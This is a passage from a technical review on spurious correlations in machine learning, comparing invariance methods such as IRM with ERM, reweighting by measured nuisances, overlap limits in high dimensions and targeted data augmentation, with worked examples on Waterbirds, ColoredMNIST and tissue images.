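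ERM benefited somewhat in the known-groups version because Qiao and Low weighted every environment equally. When the environments are the four groups, equal weighting is already a form of covariate adjustment. This probably explains much of the difference between the 86.7% here and the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 for ordinary ERM on Waterbirds.

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures, also using a pre-trained ResNet-50. They treated each year of FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 types of land use, as an environment. ERM and IRM both reached 46.7% test accuracy, but in the worst region ERM scored 30.7% and IRM 29.1%. On photographs from wildlife cameras, IRM did worse than ERM. ResNet-50 is small by current standards, so neither comparison shows how invariance penalties would affect a large modern network.

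### More diverse environments or less biased data?

The image experiments of Zhou and colleagues are more favourable to IRM. On ColoredMNIST, they compared IRM and ERM with an "oracle" trained on greyscale images, which cannot use colour at all. Another method, Adv-Color, receives the coloured images but has a penalty that suppresses colour information. Accuracy in the test environment was:

| Training images | Greyscale oracle | Adv-Color | IRM | ERM |
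|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

As the data increase, IRM's lead over ERM falls from three points to one, and its gap to the oracle falls from ten points to two. With little data, most of the avoidable error therefore remains with either method. The comparison with the oracle is slightly unfair because the oracle's greyscale images are also simpler inputs. Adv-Color avoids that problem, and its results are much closer to IRM's than to the oracle's.

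These numbers can't come from the original ColoredMNIST, where flipped labels limit a shape-based classifier to about 75% accuracy. The version here must have fewer flipped labels, at least in the test set. That makes shape a better predictor and makes ERM less likely to rely on colour.

Zhou and colleagues also compared "low diversity" with "high diversity" training data. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

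| Dataset | ERM, low | IRM, low | Group DRO, low | ERM, high | IRM, high | Group DRO, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% | 61% | not reported | 76% | 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76% | 82% | 85% | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 79% | 84% | 86% | 87% |

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhou and colleagues created "high diversity" by reducing the bias shared by the environments from 0.9 to 0. This makes the environments more informative, as they intended, but it also weakens the spurious correlation. The weaker correlation seems to have the larger effect, since ERM, which ignores differences between environments, gained 16 points on Waterbirds while IRM gained 12. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from six points to two, but it should have grown if IRM were benefiting from better information about which features are unstable.

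ColoredMNIST is a cleaner test. Colour disagrees with the label at some rate in each environment, and the researchers varied only the gap between those rates. At low diversity the gap is zero, so the environments are statistically identical and comparing them cannot show that colour is unstable. IRM still beat ERM by seven points, compared with eight at high diversity. Most of its lead must therefore come from something other than comparing environments, perhaps from the penalty's side effects on training.

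### Invariance that holds only in training

An invariance penalty could also fail because the learned features are invariant in the training environments and nowhere else. To test this, Galstyan and colleagues split a network's error in new environments into four parts. They treat the network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier, and write the error as e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + e₃:

- e₀ is the error in the training environments.
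- e₁ is the increase when one takes the features in the new environments and fits the best possible linear classifier to them. A large value means that the features no longer separate the labels.
- e₂ is the further increase when a single linear classifier has to fit the training and new environments together.
- e₃ is the rest, which arises because the network uses the classifier it learned in training instead of that shared one.

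Calculating e₁ and e₂ requires labels from the new environments, so the method diagnoses a failure after it has happened. Galstyan and colleagues also tested whether the features were invariant by measuring how well a linear classifier could identify the environment from them. IRM's constraint does not require this kind of invariance.

The method was first applied to an unusual version of ColoredMNIST. In each of five environments, every digit has its own colour, represented by a random vector of 50 numbers instead of red or green. New environments have new colours. Nearly all the algorithms, including ERM, learned features that were indistinguishable across the training environments but easy to tell apart in new ones. The error in new environments was usually above 80%, and almost all of it was in e₂ and e₃.

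The dimension of the colours probably contributes to this. Three training environments with at most ten digits contain at most 30 colours, and a linear rule can assign any labels to 30 random vectors in a 50-dimensional space. A network can therefore recognise every training digit by colour alone and produce the same output for it in each environment. These features are perfectly invariant in training, so an invariance penalty does not discourage them. Deng and Jia described the same problem in 2022 for backgrounds that take few distinct values.

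One method succeeded by penalising the statistical dependence between the features and the environment. At the right penalty weight, its features were invariant in all the environments, and its error was 9% in both old and new ones. At a tenth of that weight, the error stayed above 70%. So on this dataset, achieving invariance in new environments solved the problem.

On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, the best algorithms failed mainly through e₁, and features that were harder to trace to a hospital did not lead to lower error. As training made the features more invariant, they often became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospitals.

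Galstyan and colleagues then trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. These features still differed clearly between hospitals, yet ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM's error on the same features was 8.1%. The ERM result shows that a classifier can work well in a new hospital without invariant features. The improvement doesn't show that invariance caused the earlier failure, because the two networks also had different architectures and only one was pre-trained.

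### Label noise

Qiao and Low propose that invariance methods help mainly when some training labels are wrong. For example, a network large enough to memorise individual images might be trained on 1,000 images in which the colour matches the true label 99% of the time. If all the labels are correct, the network has to memorise ten exceptions when it classifies by colour and none when it classifies by shape. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, it has to memorise about 255 images when using colour and about 250 when using shape, so the advantage of using shape halves from ten images to about five.

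In general, the colour classifier has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more images than the shape classifier, where n is the number of images, γ is how often the colour matches the true label, and η is the share of wrong labels. Qiao and Low prove for linear classifiers that, with high probability, the colour classifier has the smaller weight vector overall if

‖w_shape‖² − ‖w_colour‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

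The left side is the extra weight it takes to recognise a shape instead of a colour, and C is the average extra weight it takes to memorise an image. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weight vector that fits the data, so more label noise pushes ERM towards colour. More data has the opposite effect.

IRM resists memorisation because its penalty discourages confident predictions. As found earlier, the IRMv1 penalty vanishes once a classifier fits the training data with large margins, but it is substantial at smaller ones. The slope in the penalty, m/(1 + eᵐ) for a margin m, rises until the margin is about 1.3 and then falls. If every image had that margin and λ were 100, the penalty would be about 8 per environment, while a classifier with no information has a log loss of only 0.69. A solution that memorises everything exists at much larger margins, but training may never reach it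 because the penalty is so high in between.

Experiments on ColoredMNIST support the explanation. ERM did about as well as IRM and REx with almost no added noise, but its accuracy fell much faster than theirs as Qiao and Low added more. After long training with 25% of labels changed, ERM and group DRO had memorised many of the wrong labels, while IRM and REx had memorised few.

The explanation fits the results on photographs much less well. With 10% of labels wrong, IRM had a lower worst-group accuracy than ERM in all four comparisons in the table above. REx did better than ERM on the mixed versions and worse on the others. Qiao and Low suggest that pre-trained networks need so few training steps that they memorise little, so IRM has less memorisation to prevent. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn in photographs. Red and green are much easier to distinguish than digits, but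 gender is not obviously easier to recognise than hair colour.

### Tests in which the nuisance is still useful

A benchmark can also favour ERM because the spurious correlation persists in the test environment. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in a new ColoredMNIST environment, as it does on average in training, a classifier that uses only colour would be 85% accurate, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. The shape classifier, which is the invariant one, is better only when colour matches the label less than 75% of the time. The usual test environment reverses the correlation, which strongly favours invariance, but a new hospital or camera may differ much less from the old ones.

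Salaudeen and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, cited in Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), that many benchmarks have this flaw. It does not seem to be the whole explanation, because invariance methods can lose even when the test penalises use of the nuisance. On the mixed Waterbirds data with correct labels, IRM and REx trailed ERM by about three points in worst-group accuracy, although the worst group usually consists of images whose nuisance points to the wrong label. A more likely reason there is that the two environments are too similar. The share of birds on their usual background differs between them by only a few percentage points, compared with ten points for colour in ColoredMNIST.

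### Using unstable features deliberately

Discarding spurious features may be a mistake if they are often still informative. Zuo and Wang analyse a case in which the invariant features are incomplete. The target is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unobserved. Another variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + separate noise, does not affect Y but carries information about C₁, as a laboratory measurement might about a patient's underlying condition. C₁, C₂ and both noise terms each have variance 1.

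Predicting Y from C₂ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Adding X reduces it to 1.5. If the noise in X later changes to variance q and the predictor stays the same, the error becomes 1.25 + 0.25q, so X remains useful until its noise variance triples. If the mean of C₁ shifts by 2 instead, the error rises to 6 without X and only to 2.5 with it. An invariance method would keep none of the observed variables in this case, because the shift changes the relation between Y and every combination of them.

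Their method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, decides separately for each new environment:

1. Fit one predictor for each candidate subset of the inputs, using all the training data.
2. Summarise the inputs in each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses this summary to choose the subset with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, calculate the summary from unlabelled data and apply the rule.

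They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as inputs and each of 730 days as an environment. Its mean squared error was 33.8, against 35.1 for least squares on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only variables whose relation to the target is stable, rejected every subset, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible model that let every coefficient vary with the summary had the lowest error, 30.4. On US census data with 590 input columns, all the differences were very small.

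Unlabelled data isn't always enough to make the choice. Extra variation in C₁ and extra noise in X have the same effect on the observed inputs, but the variation makes X more useful and the noise makes it less useful. No rule based on the inputs alone can be right in both cases.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes another approach, which uses an invariant classifier's predictions as provisional labels in the new environment. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, and colour agrees with the shape-based prediction on 30% of the new images. If colour matches the true label with probability p, then 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.3, so p = 0.1. Colour therefore points to the wrong class 90% of the time, and reversing its prediction gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% from shape. The calculation uses no true labels from the new environment, but it requires shape and colour to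 be independent given the label, and shape to be better than chance.

Jiang and colleagues go further and allow the relation between the invariant features and the label to change too. Their method, LADDER, learns one set of features for predicting the label and another for the "style" of an environment. It trains a separate classifier for each training environment. Given a batch of unlabelled images from a new environment, it averages the classifiers, giving more weight to those from environments with a similar style. Style affects how much each classifier counts in the average, but is not an input to the classifiers.

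On FMoW, LADDER's accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for both ERM and IRM. Weighting all the classifiers equally gave 49.7%, so about 3 of the 3.5 points came from the features and the averaging, and only half a point came from matching styles. Matching styles mattered much more on the wildlife photographs, although LADDER did not have the best average score across species there.

LADDER's error bound also worsens as the number of nuisance dimensions grows. In the bound, which Jiang and colleagues prove, the error from estimating an environment's style with n images shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where d > 2 is the number of style dimensions. Halving this error takes eight times as many images with three dimensions and about a thousand times as many with ten. Another term depends on the number of training environments in the same way. The bound is a worst case, but it suggests that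 the method works best when environments differ in only a few ways.

### Experiments that vary the nuisance dimension

Zhou and colleagues suggest that subtle, high-dimensional shifts make DomainBed harder, but they did not measure the nuisance dimension of any benchmark, so the suggestion is untested. If they are right, IRM's lead over ERM should shrink as the nuisance dimension grows and the number of environments stays fixed. Adding enough varied environments should restore the lead.

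Qiao and Low hypothesise instead that when each training environment has its own spurious patterns, all of them together may be harder to learn than the invariant feature, so ERM would learn the invariant feature unaided. Like the earlier hypothesis, this predicts a small gap between IRM and ERM, but with both methods doing well in new environments rather than badly. On FMoW, ERM lost 9.1 points between familiar and new years and IRM lost 8.9. These drops fit the earlier hypothesis slightly better, though satellite images from different years can differ for many reasons besides nuisance features.

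None of the benchmarks above varies the nuisance dimension alone. ColoredMNIST and DomainBed also differ in their images, labels, number of environments and correlation strength. The simulations by Rosenfeld, Chen, Wald and their colleagues, from 2020 to 2022, come closer, but they varied the number of environments or inputs and kept the number of spurious dimensions fixed.

Zuo and Wang added up to eight inputs unrelated to the target. Their method's error rose only from 2.11 to 2.15, while the more flexible model's error rose from 1.81 to 3.02. These inputs don't predict the target in any environment, so they make learning harder without adding spurious features.

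A researcher could test more directly whether dimension is the cause by gradually shortening the 50-number colour vectors of Galstyan and colleagues, while keeping the digits, the number of environments and the perfect match between colour and digit the same. If it is, the invariance methods should start to work once the vectors are too short for a simple rule to fit all the training colours.

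## Weighting the data by a measured nuisance

Covariate adjustment uses a record of the nuisance instead of a comparison between environments. How much data it needs depends on how well the nuisance predicts the label. A nuisance with many independent parts can predict the label so well that weighting leaves almost no usable data.

### The weight

Let y be the label, z the nuisance and x the input. The training data have the distribution p(z) · p(y | z) · p(x | y, z). Covariate adjustment multiplies the loss on each example by

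w = p(y) / p(y | z),

which turns the distribution into

w · p(z) · p(y | z) · p(x | y, z) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x | y, z).

The weight cancels the factor p(y | z), which linked the label to the nuisance, so the label and nuisance are independent in the weighted data. It preserves the overall shares of labels and nuisance values, and the distribution of images for each combination of label and nuisance. Puli and colleagues derived this weight in 2021. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) used the equivalent form p(y)p(z)/p(y, z) for a binary label and a binary nuisance.

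Makar and colleagues also prove that balancing the data this way leads to a robust classifier. They assume that the label affects the image only through certain features, such as the animal's shape, and that the image determines those features exactly. The most accurate classifier on the balanced data then uses only those features, and its error is the same however the nuisance relates to the label.

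Suppose there are 1,000 photographs: 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 50 camels on grass and 450 camels on sand. A cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and a cow on sand gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250.

Subsampling, as in DFR, reaches the same balance but keeps only 50 photographs per group, or 200 in all. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. (All such weights lose much of their force once a network fits every training example.)

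These methods need groups with several examples each, but grouping by an image patch typically gives groups of one. Each patch then occurs once, with one label, so estimating p(y | z) by counting gives 1 for every photograph. If the labels are equally common, every photograph gets the same weight, and the weighted loss is the ERM loss. Subsampling also fails, because no patch occurs with both labels. In group DRO, the worst group is a single photograph, which encourages the network to memorise it.

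A model of p(y | z) can share information between similar patches, but a flexible one can also memorise the training labels, which again gives an estimate of 1. Puli and colleagues avoid this by cross-fitting, which means they compute each example's weight with a model that was not trained on that example.

Grouping also fails when the label is continuous, such as a person's age. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) addresses this by sharing information between nuisance values that have similar distributions of the label. This helps when one nuisance value has few examples in a range of the label but a similar nuisance value has more. It helps less when each nuisance value occupies its own range of the label, because there is then little information to share.

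### The backdoor formula

Statisticians use the same adjustment to estimate the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. A confounder is a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives an example in which the treatment is smoking, the outcome is life expectancy, and occupation may influence both.

The backdoor criterion states which variables z are enough to remove the confounding. They must block every backdoor path, meaning every chain of influences that links treatment and outcome through an arrow pointing into the treatment. None of them may be an effect of the treatment. If z meets these conditions, the distribution of outcome o after setting the treatment to t is

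p(o | do(t)) = Σ p(z) · p(o | t, z), summed over all values of z.

The formula applies to photographs if the label is the treatment and the image is the outcome. It becomes Σ p(z) · p(x | y, z), which is the distribution of images with label y in the weighted data. For cows, this is the distribution of photographs we would see if cows stood on each background as often as animals in general do.

The sum is simple when the background is only grass or sand. But Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck (2023) note in *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* that the number of terms grows exponentially with the dimension of z. A background of 784 black-or-white pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible values. Drawing backgrounds at random doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate has a very high variance when nearly every draw is a poor match for the outcome in question.

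Israel and colleagues train an additional model to propose values of z that fit the treatment and outcome, then correct for favouring those values. This gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the desired probability, which introduces some bias but greatly reduces the variance. In simulations with linear relationships and Gaussian noise, where they could calculate the right answer, the method beat random sampling as the dimension grew. Their X-ray experiments had no known right answer, so they could compare the results only qualitatively.

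### Effective sample size

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few examples with large weights can dominate. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

The average weight is 1, so in a large sample n_eff is a fraction 1/E[w²] of the data, where E[w²] is the average squared weight. In the example with 1,000 photographs, E[w²] = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² ≈ 2.8, so the fraction is 36%. More generally, if the labels are equally common and a two-valued background agrees with the label with probability a, the fraction is 4a(1 − a), regardless of how many pixels the background fills.

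The background of d weak pixels, each drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), behaves very differently. If s is the sum of the pixels, the log-odds in favour of the true label are 2ηys, which gives

w = (1 + exp(−2ηys)) / 2.

Here ys has mean dη and variance d. The average of exp(−2ηys) is therefore 1, and the average of its square is exp(4η²d). Expanding w² gives E[w²] = (3 + exp(4η²d))/4, so the effective fraction of the data is

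4 / (3 + exp(4η²d)).

The following figures, like the 36% above, are the author's calculations. They use η = 0.1 for the pixels and assume equally common labels.

| Background | Accuracy from the background alone | Effective fraction of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 54% | 99% |
| 100 independent pixels | 84% | 7% |
| 400 independent pixels | 98% | less than one in a million |
| 784 independent pixels | 99.7% | about one in ten trillion |
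| 784 pixels, any two with correlation 0.1 | 62% | 89% |
| Two values, any number of pixels | 90% | 36% |

How hard it is to adjust for independent pixels depends only on η²d, so the number of pixels alone doesn't determine it. A correlation of 0.1 between the pixels makes all 784 easy to adjust for.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine the effective fraction either. A two-valued background that is 84% accurate leaves an effective fraction of 53%, compared with 7% for the 100 pixels. Both values of the two-valued background predict the animal equally well, but some of the 100-pixel backgrounds predict it almost with certainty, and the rare photographs that contradict them get very large weights.

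With 784 pixels, weighting cannot balance the data because most of the photographs it would have to upweight are missing. A typical photograph of a cow has a background sum of about 78. In the balanced population that the weights should imitate, a quarter of all photographs would have backgrounds that point to the wrong animal at least that strongly, compared with about one in 90 million in the training distribution.

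An effective sample size calculated from a small dataset can therefore be misleadingly high. With 100 pixels, the photographs that contribute most to E[w²] have sums around four standard deviations from the average for their label, and only about three in 100,000 lie that far out in the relevant direction. A dataset of a few thousand will usually contain none, so its weights will look more even than they should.

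### Summaries of the nuisance

A one-dimensional summary of the nuisance can be enough for the adjustment. A balancing score is a summary b(z) such that, among examples with the same b(z), the rest of z gives no information about the label. For a two-valued label, the probability p(y | z) is a balancing score, known in causal inference as the propensity score. The sum of the pixels is another, because the log-odds depend on the pixels only through their sum.

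Summaries of this kind solve the grouping problem. No two backgrounds are identical, but many photographs have nearly identical sums, so a researcher can sort the photographs into ranges of the sum and compare cows with camels within each range. Summaries also make estimation easier, because modelling the label from one number takes far less data than modelling it from 784.

But the weights stay the same, because the label has the same probability given the sum as it does given all the pixels. The effective sample size with 784 pixels is therefore still about one ten-trillionth of the data. If the photographs are sorted by their sums, nearly all of those at one end show cows and nearly all of those at the other show camels. A summary that keeps all the nuisance's information about the label also keeps the lack of overlap between the classes.

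Text raises the same issue. Keith and colleagues explain that researchers must reduce text to word counts, topics or a similar representation before they can adjust for it. In one study they review, Kiciman and colleagues (2018) estimated the effect of alcohol use on college success from the Twitter posts of more than 63,000 students. They reduced each student's earlier posts to word counts and compared students with similar propensity scores, which assumes that the word counts capture all the confounders.

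### Strict overlap in many dimensions

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove that overlap becomes a stronger assumption as the number of measured variables grows. Researchers often measure more variables to make it more plausible that they have captured all the confounding, but the extra variables also make the treatment easier to predict, which reduces overlap.

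Their theorem is about strict overlap, which requires a constant c > 0 such that c ≤ p(y | z) ≤ 1 − c for almost every z. Their paper is about treatments, which correspond to labels here. Ordinary overlap requires only that these probabilities be strictly between 0 and 1. The constant limits how much weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If the labels are equally common, no weight can exceed 0.5/c, and the effective fraction of the data is at least 4c(1 − c). For c = 0.1, this minimum is 36%, the same as the effective fraction for the two-valued background, where the probabilities are exactly 0.1 and 0.9.

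The proof has three steps. Strict overlap limits the ratio between the probability of any background for cows and its probability for camels. This in turn limits the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the overall difference between two distributions, to a number B that doesn't depend on the dimension. For equally common labels,

B = 1/(c(1 − c)) − 4.

Finally, the difference between cows and camels in the average of any function of the background is at most √B times that function's standard deviation. Applied to the direction in which the two averages differ most, this gives

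average difference in means per variable ≤ √(B · λ/d),

where d is the number of variables and λ is the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix for either label, whichever is smaller. If the variables are independent with variance 1, then λ = 1. For c = 0.1, the bound is 0.27 with 100 variables, 0.095 with 784 and 0.027 with 10,000. With many independent variables, strict overlap is therefore possible only if cows and camels are almost identical on the average variable.

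The bound doesn't have to shrink as d grows if the variables are highly correlated, because λ can then grow in proportion to d. If every pair of variables has correlation 0.1, the bound levels off at about 0.84. So the theorem, too, allows a nuisance that fills many pixels but varies mainly in a few directions.

The theorem gives only a necessary condition for strict overlap, which can fail in far fewer dimensions than the theorem's limit. Suppose each pixel is +1 or −1 and independently agrees with the label 55% of the time, so that its mean differs by 0.2 between the two classes. For c = 0.1, the theorem rules out strict overlap above 176 pixels. Strict overlap already fails at 11 pixels, because a background whose pixels all agree with the label "cow" makes a cow just over 90% likely (author's calculation).

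D'Amour and colleagues note that for Gaussian variables, strict overlap fails even in one dimension unless the two distributions are identical, because sufficiently extreme values are always almost conclusive about which distribution they came from. Yet weighting by the single Gaussian pixel above loses only 1% of the data. Violating strict overlap isn't necessarily a practical problem, since the condition exists to provide worst-case guarantees. Weighting by all 784 pixels loses so much data because nearly conclusive backgrounds are then typical instead of rare.

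They also show that, under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the label from the nuisance alone with accuracy above 1 − c, which gives a simple check on c. If a network reaches 99.7% from the background, c is at most 0.003, which would allow weights of up to about 167.

### Sparsity and trimming

D'Amour and colleagues describe two kinds of structure under which strict overlap remains plausible in high dimensions. The first is sparsity, where the label does not depend on the other measured variables once a few of them are known. Strict overlap for those few variables then implies strict overlap for the full set.

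The second is a hidden variable with few values that explains all of the dependence between the label and the measured variables. Suppose that scanner type is the only link between pneumonia and the pixels outside the lungs, and that between 10% and 90% of the patients scanned on each type have pneumonia. Strict overlap then holds with c = 0.1 no matter how many of these pixels are measured, because they contain no more information about pneumonia than scanner type does. But these are assumptions about how the data arose, and D'Amour and colleagues warn that they may not be plausible.

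When overlap fails, researchers often trim the data by discarding examples for which p(y | z) is below a threshold c or above 1 − c. The share that remains is at most the error rate of the best classifier that uses only the nuisance, divided by c, so it approaches zero as the nuisance comes to predict the label perfectly. For 784 independent pixels and c = 0.1, this limit is 2.6%, and the actual share is about 0.73%. With 100 pixels, about half of the examples remain (author's calculations).

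Trimming also leaves only the cases that are ambiguous given the nuisance, so an average treatment effect calculated from the remaining data applies only to those cases, unless the effect is the same for everyone. For the photographs, the corresponding assumption is that a cow's shape looks the same on every background. Even if that is true, a network trained on the remaining photographs has seen only backgrounds that look about equally like grass and sand, and there is no guarantee of how it will respond to an obvious meadow.

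D'Amour and colleagues therefore suggest changing the variables instead of the sample, by removing information that predicts the treatment but isn't needed to control confounding.

### Backdoor adjustment in deep networks

Deep-learning methods usually make the backdoor sum manageable by replacing the nuisance with a short list of values. *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Interventional Emotion Recognition Network, which classifies the emotion in an image. The network separates emotion features from context features, combines the emotion features with each context on a list, and averages the resulting predictions. This average weights every context equally, whereas the backdoor formula weights each one by how common it is.

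In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) rewrite the formula as a weight, much as above, but with the invariant feature in place of the label. They estimate the weights using a Fourier transform of the data and K-means clustering, which sorts examples into a fixed number of clusters.

A short list of nuisance values improves precision but leaves part of the spurious correlation in place, because it ignores the variation within each value. Suppose one adjusts for the 100-pixel background only by recording whether it looks more like grass or more like sand. The weights are moderate, and the effective fraction of the data rises from 7% to 53%. But among the grassy backgrounds, the strongly grassy ones still occur more often with cows. After the adjustment, the background still predicts the label with 73% accuracy, down from 84% (author's calculation).

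Adjusting for the wrong variable can also create a correlation. Keith and colleagues give the example of a college that awards scholarships for musical talent or high grades. The two may be unrelated among all students, but a scholarship holder without musical talent almost certainly has high grades. Adjusting for the scholarship would therefore introduce a bias.

Qin and colleagues stress this danger and argue that the right adjustment depends on where the spurious correlation comes from. They reject the usual explanation, that the label and the spurious feature share a hidden cause, partly because ERM fails on a biased version of ColoredMNIST. That inference seems weak, because ERM will use colour whenever it helps predict the label, whatever the source of the correlation.

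Weighting can't correct for a nuisance that nobody recorded, and recent methods still depend on having the relevant nuisances recorded. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), which applies propensity scores to image generators, explicitly assumes that the recorded attributes account for all the bias between the main label and the output.

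### Selecting the nuisances that matter

Recording every variable is risky too, since each additional one that predicts the label reduces overlap. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, show that one can ignore many of these variables. Their example is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. The photograph depends on the quality of the camera and on the patient's sex, which affects the shape of the retina. High sugar intake and kidney disease may accompany retinopathy, but they are unlikely to affect the photograph except through retinopathy, so one can ignore them.

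They prove that it is enough to make the label independent of the variables that directly affect the image, so overlap has to hold only for those variables. This resembles D'Amour and colleagues' suggestion to remove unneeded information from the variables.

To find the relevant variables, Zheng and Makar apply two tests to each one:

1. Is it related to the label, given all the other recorded variables? If not, drop it.
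2. Is it related to the image, given the label and all the other recorded variables? If not, drop it.

The second test is difficult because tests of independence lose power in high dimensions, and an image has many thousands of pixels. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict the recorded variables from the image. They run the test on the other half, using the network's predictions in place of the image. This works in theory if some network of the chosen kind could predict each relevant variable perfectly, or almost perfectly if the variable is binary.

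They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds with 12 recorded variables. The background agreed with the kind of bird about 75% of the time, and a camera artefact (small black patches) did so about 65% of the time. The other ten variables affected the label but not the image. The method identified exactly the two relevant variables in all ten simulations. Testing on the raw images found both in one simulation and only one of the two in each of the other nine.

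Adjusting for only selected nuisance variables can preserve a great deal of data. With equally common labels, adjusting for the background and the artefact leaves an effective fraction of about 64%. If each of the ten other variables also agreed with the label 65% of the time, and all 12 were independent given the label, adjusting for all of them would reduce the fraction to about 4% (author's calculation) and raise the number of groups from 8 to 8,192.

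After selecting the variables, Zheng and Makar estimate the weights by permutation. They copy the data, shuffle the copy's labels to break any link between label and nuisance, and train a classifier to tell the copy from the original. The odds that a pair of label and nuisance comes from the copy equal the weight p(y)/p(y | z). This also works for continuous variables, for which counting is impossible.

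They add a penalty on any dependence between the network's features and the selected nuisances, extending an idea from Makar and colleagues. The penalty has to be computed on the weighted data. In the original data, a cow's shape is correlated with grass, so making the features independent of the background would remove information about the shape. In the weighted data, shape and background are independent, so the penalty can reduce the variance of the estimates without excluding the right classifier.

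On the Waterbirds data, this combination did better under a reversed correlation than the same method with all 12 variables. The evidence from the retinopathy photographs is weaker. Zheng and Makar added a single artefact correlated with the diagnosis and then reversed the correlation. The AUC was 0.69 for ordinary training, 0.68 for weighting alone and 0.72 (standard error 0.026) for weighting with the penalty. Poor overlap probably doesn't explain why weighting alone failed to help, because there was only one binary nuisance. The network may have fitted its training data too closely for the weights to matter.

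Selection helps only when just a few of the recorded variables affect the image. Zheng and Makar acknowledge that if many do, overlap can fail again, and that no learning method can then generalise to the missing combinations without strong assumptions or more data.

More recent work narrows the list of nuisances in other ways. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for attributes of a text that are correlated with the label, then tests which of them a trained classifier relies on. This finds the current model's shortcuts, but a retrained model might rely on others. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), which concerns models that combine images and text, limits the computation needed to handle many spurious attributes by correcting only the 10% of categories that depend most on them.

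*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses regression instead of weighting. To find spurious measures of a text's quality, it recalculates each measure on copies with the words scrambled. If the scores still separate the labels, the measure must reflect something superficial, such as length or vocabulary. A language model then judges the measures that pass this test. The method predicts a model's score from the remaining spurious variables jointly and subtracts that prediction. No example gets an extreme weight, but the subtraction can remove real differences in quality that are correlated with the spurious variables. For example, if longer texts are better on average, correcting for length removes part of that difference.

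## Randomising site signatures in wildlife photographs and tissue slides

Weighting only changes how much each existing example counts, so it fails when some nuisance values rarely occur with some labels. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, can create the missing combinations. If researchers can replace the background of a photograph without changing the animal, they can train a network on each species against many backgrounds.

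Randomisation suits nuisance features that appear in everything a site records, such as the view from a fixed camera, a hospital's tissue stains or the background noise at a microphone. These site signatures can fill a whole image and vary in many ways, but people often know roughly how they arise.

### Fewer environments than varying features

*Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear regression in which each environment has its own fixed attributes. Of the p_dom attributes, a few (p_robust) affect the target in every environment, as a camera's habitat affects which animals pass it. The rest are spurious, like the number of trees in view. Each attribute has variance τ² across environments, and the inputs contain it with added noise of variance σ².

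Across all possible environments, the spurious attributes are unrelated to the target. But a training set with D environments contains only D sets of these attributes, so they will correlate with the target by chance. With three hospitals, for example, some weighted sum of three colour measurements will usually reproduce the three cancer rates exactly. More slides from the same hospitals don't remove this correlation. A model can exploit it by identifying the site and predicting the label usually recorded there.

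Gao and colleagues assume unlimited data from each training environment. ERM then gives the environment-dependent features the weights

(σ²I + M)⁻¹Mβ, with M = (1/D) Σ μμᵀ,

where μ is the vector of attributes of one environment, the sum runs over the D environments, and β holds the true weights, which are zero for the spurious attributes. The matrix M has rank at most D. If D is less than p_dom, there are at least p_dom − D directions in which no training environment has any component, and ERM gives them zero weight. Part of the useful signal usually lies in those directions and is lost. The expected error on new environments therefore exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

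K(1 − D/p_dom), where K = τ²‖β‖² · γ²/(1 + γ²) and γ² = τ²/σ².

K is the excess error of a model that ignores all the environment-dependent features, useful ones included.

A targeted augmentation replaces the spurious features with random values and leaves the rest of the input alone. The random values carry no information about the target, so their weights fall to zero and the model has to learn only the p_robust useful dimensions. Once D is large enough relative to p_robust, the excess error shrinks in proportion to (log D)/D. Gao and colleagues ran simulations with five useful attributes, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. For those values and 200 environments, the theorems imply an excess error of at least 60% of K for ERM and at most about 6% of K with targeted augmentation (author's calculation).

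Generic augmentations, such as flips and random crops, change features that vary in the same way in every environment. In this model, they have no effect when data are unlimited. In simulations with 5,000 examples in total, they reduced the error by preventing memorisation of individual examples, but targeted augmentation was much better until there were about 1,000 environments.

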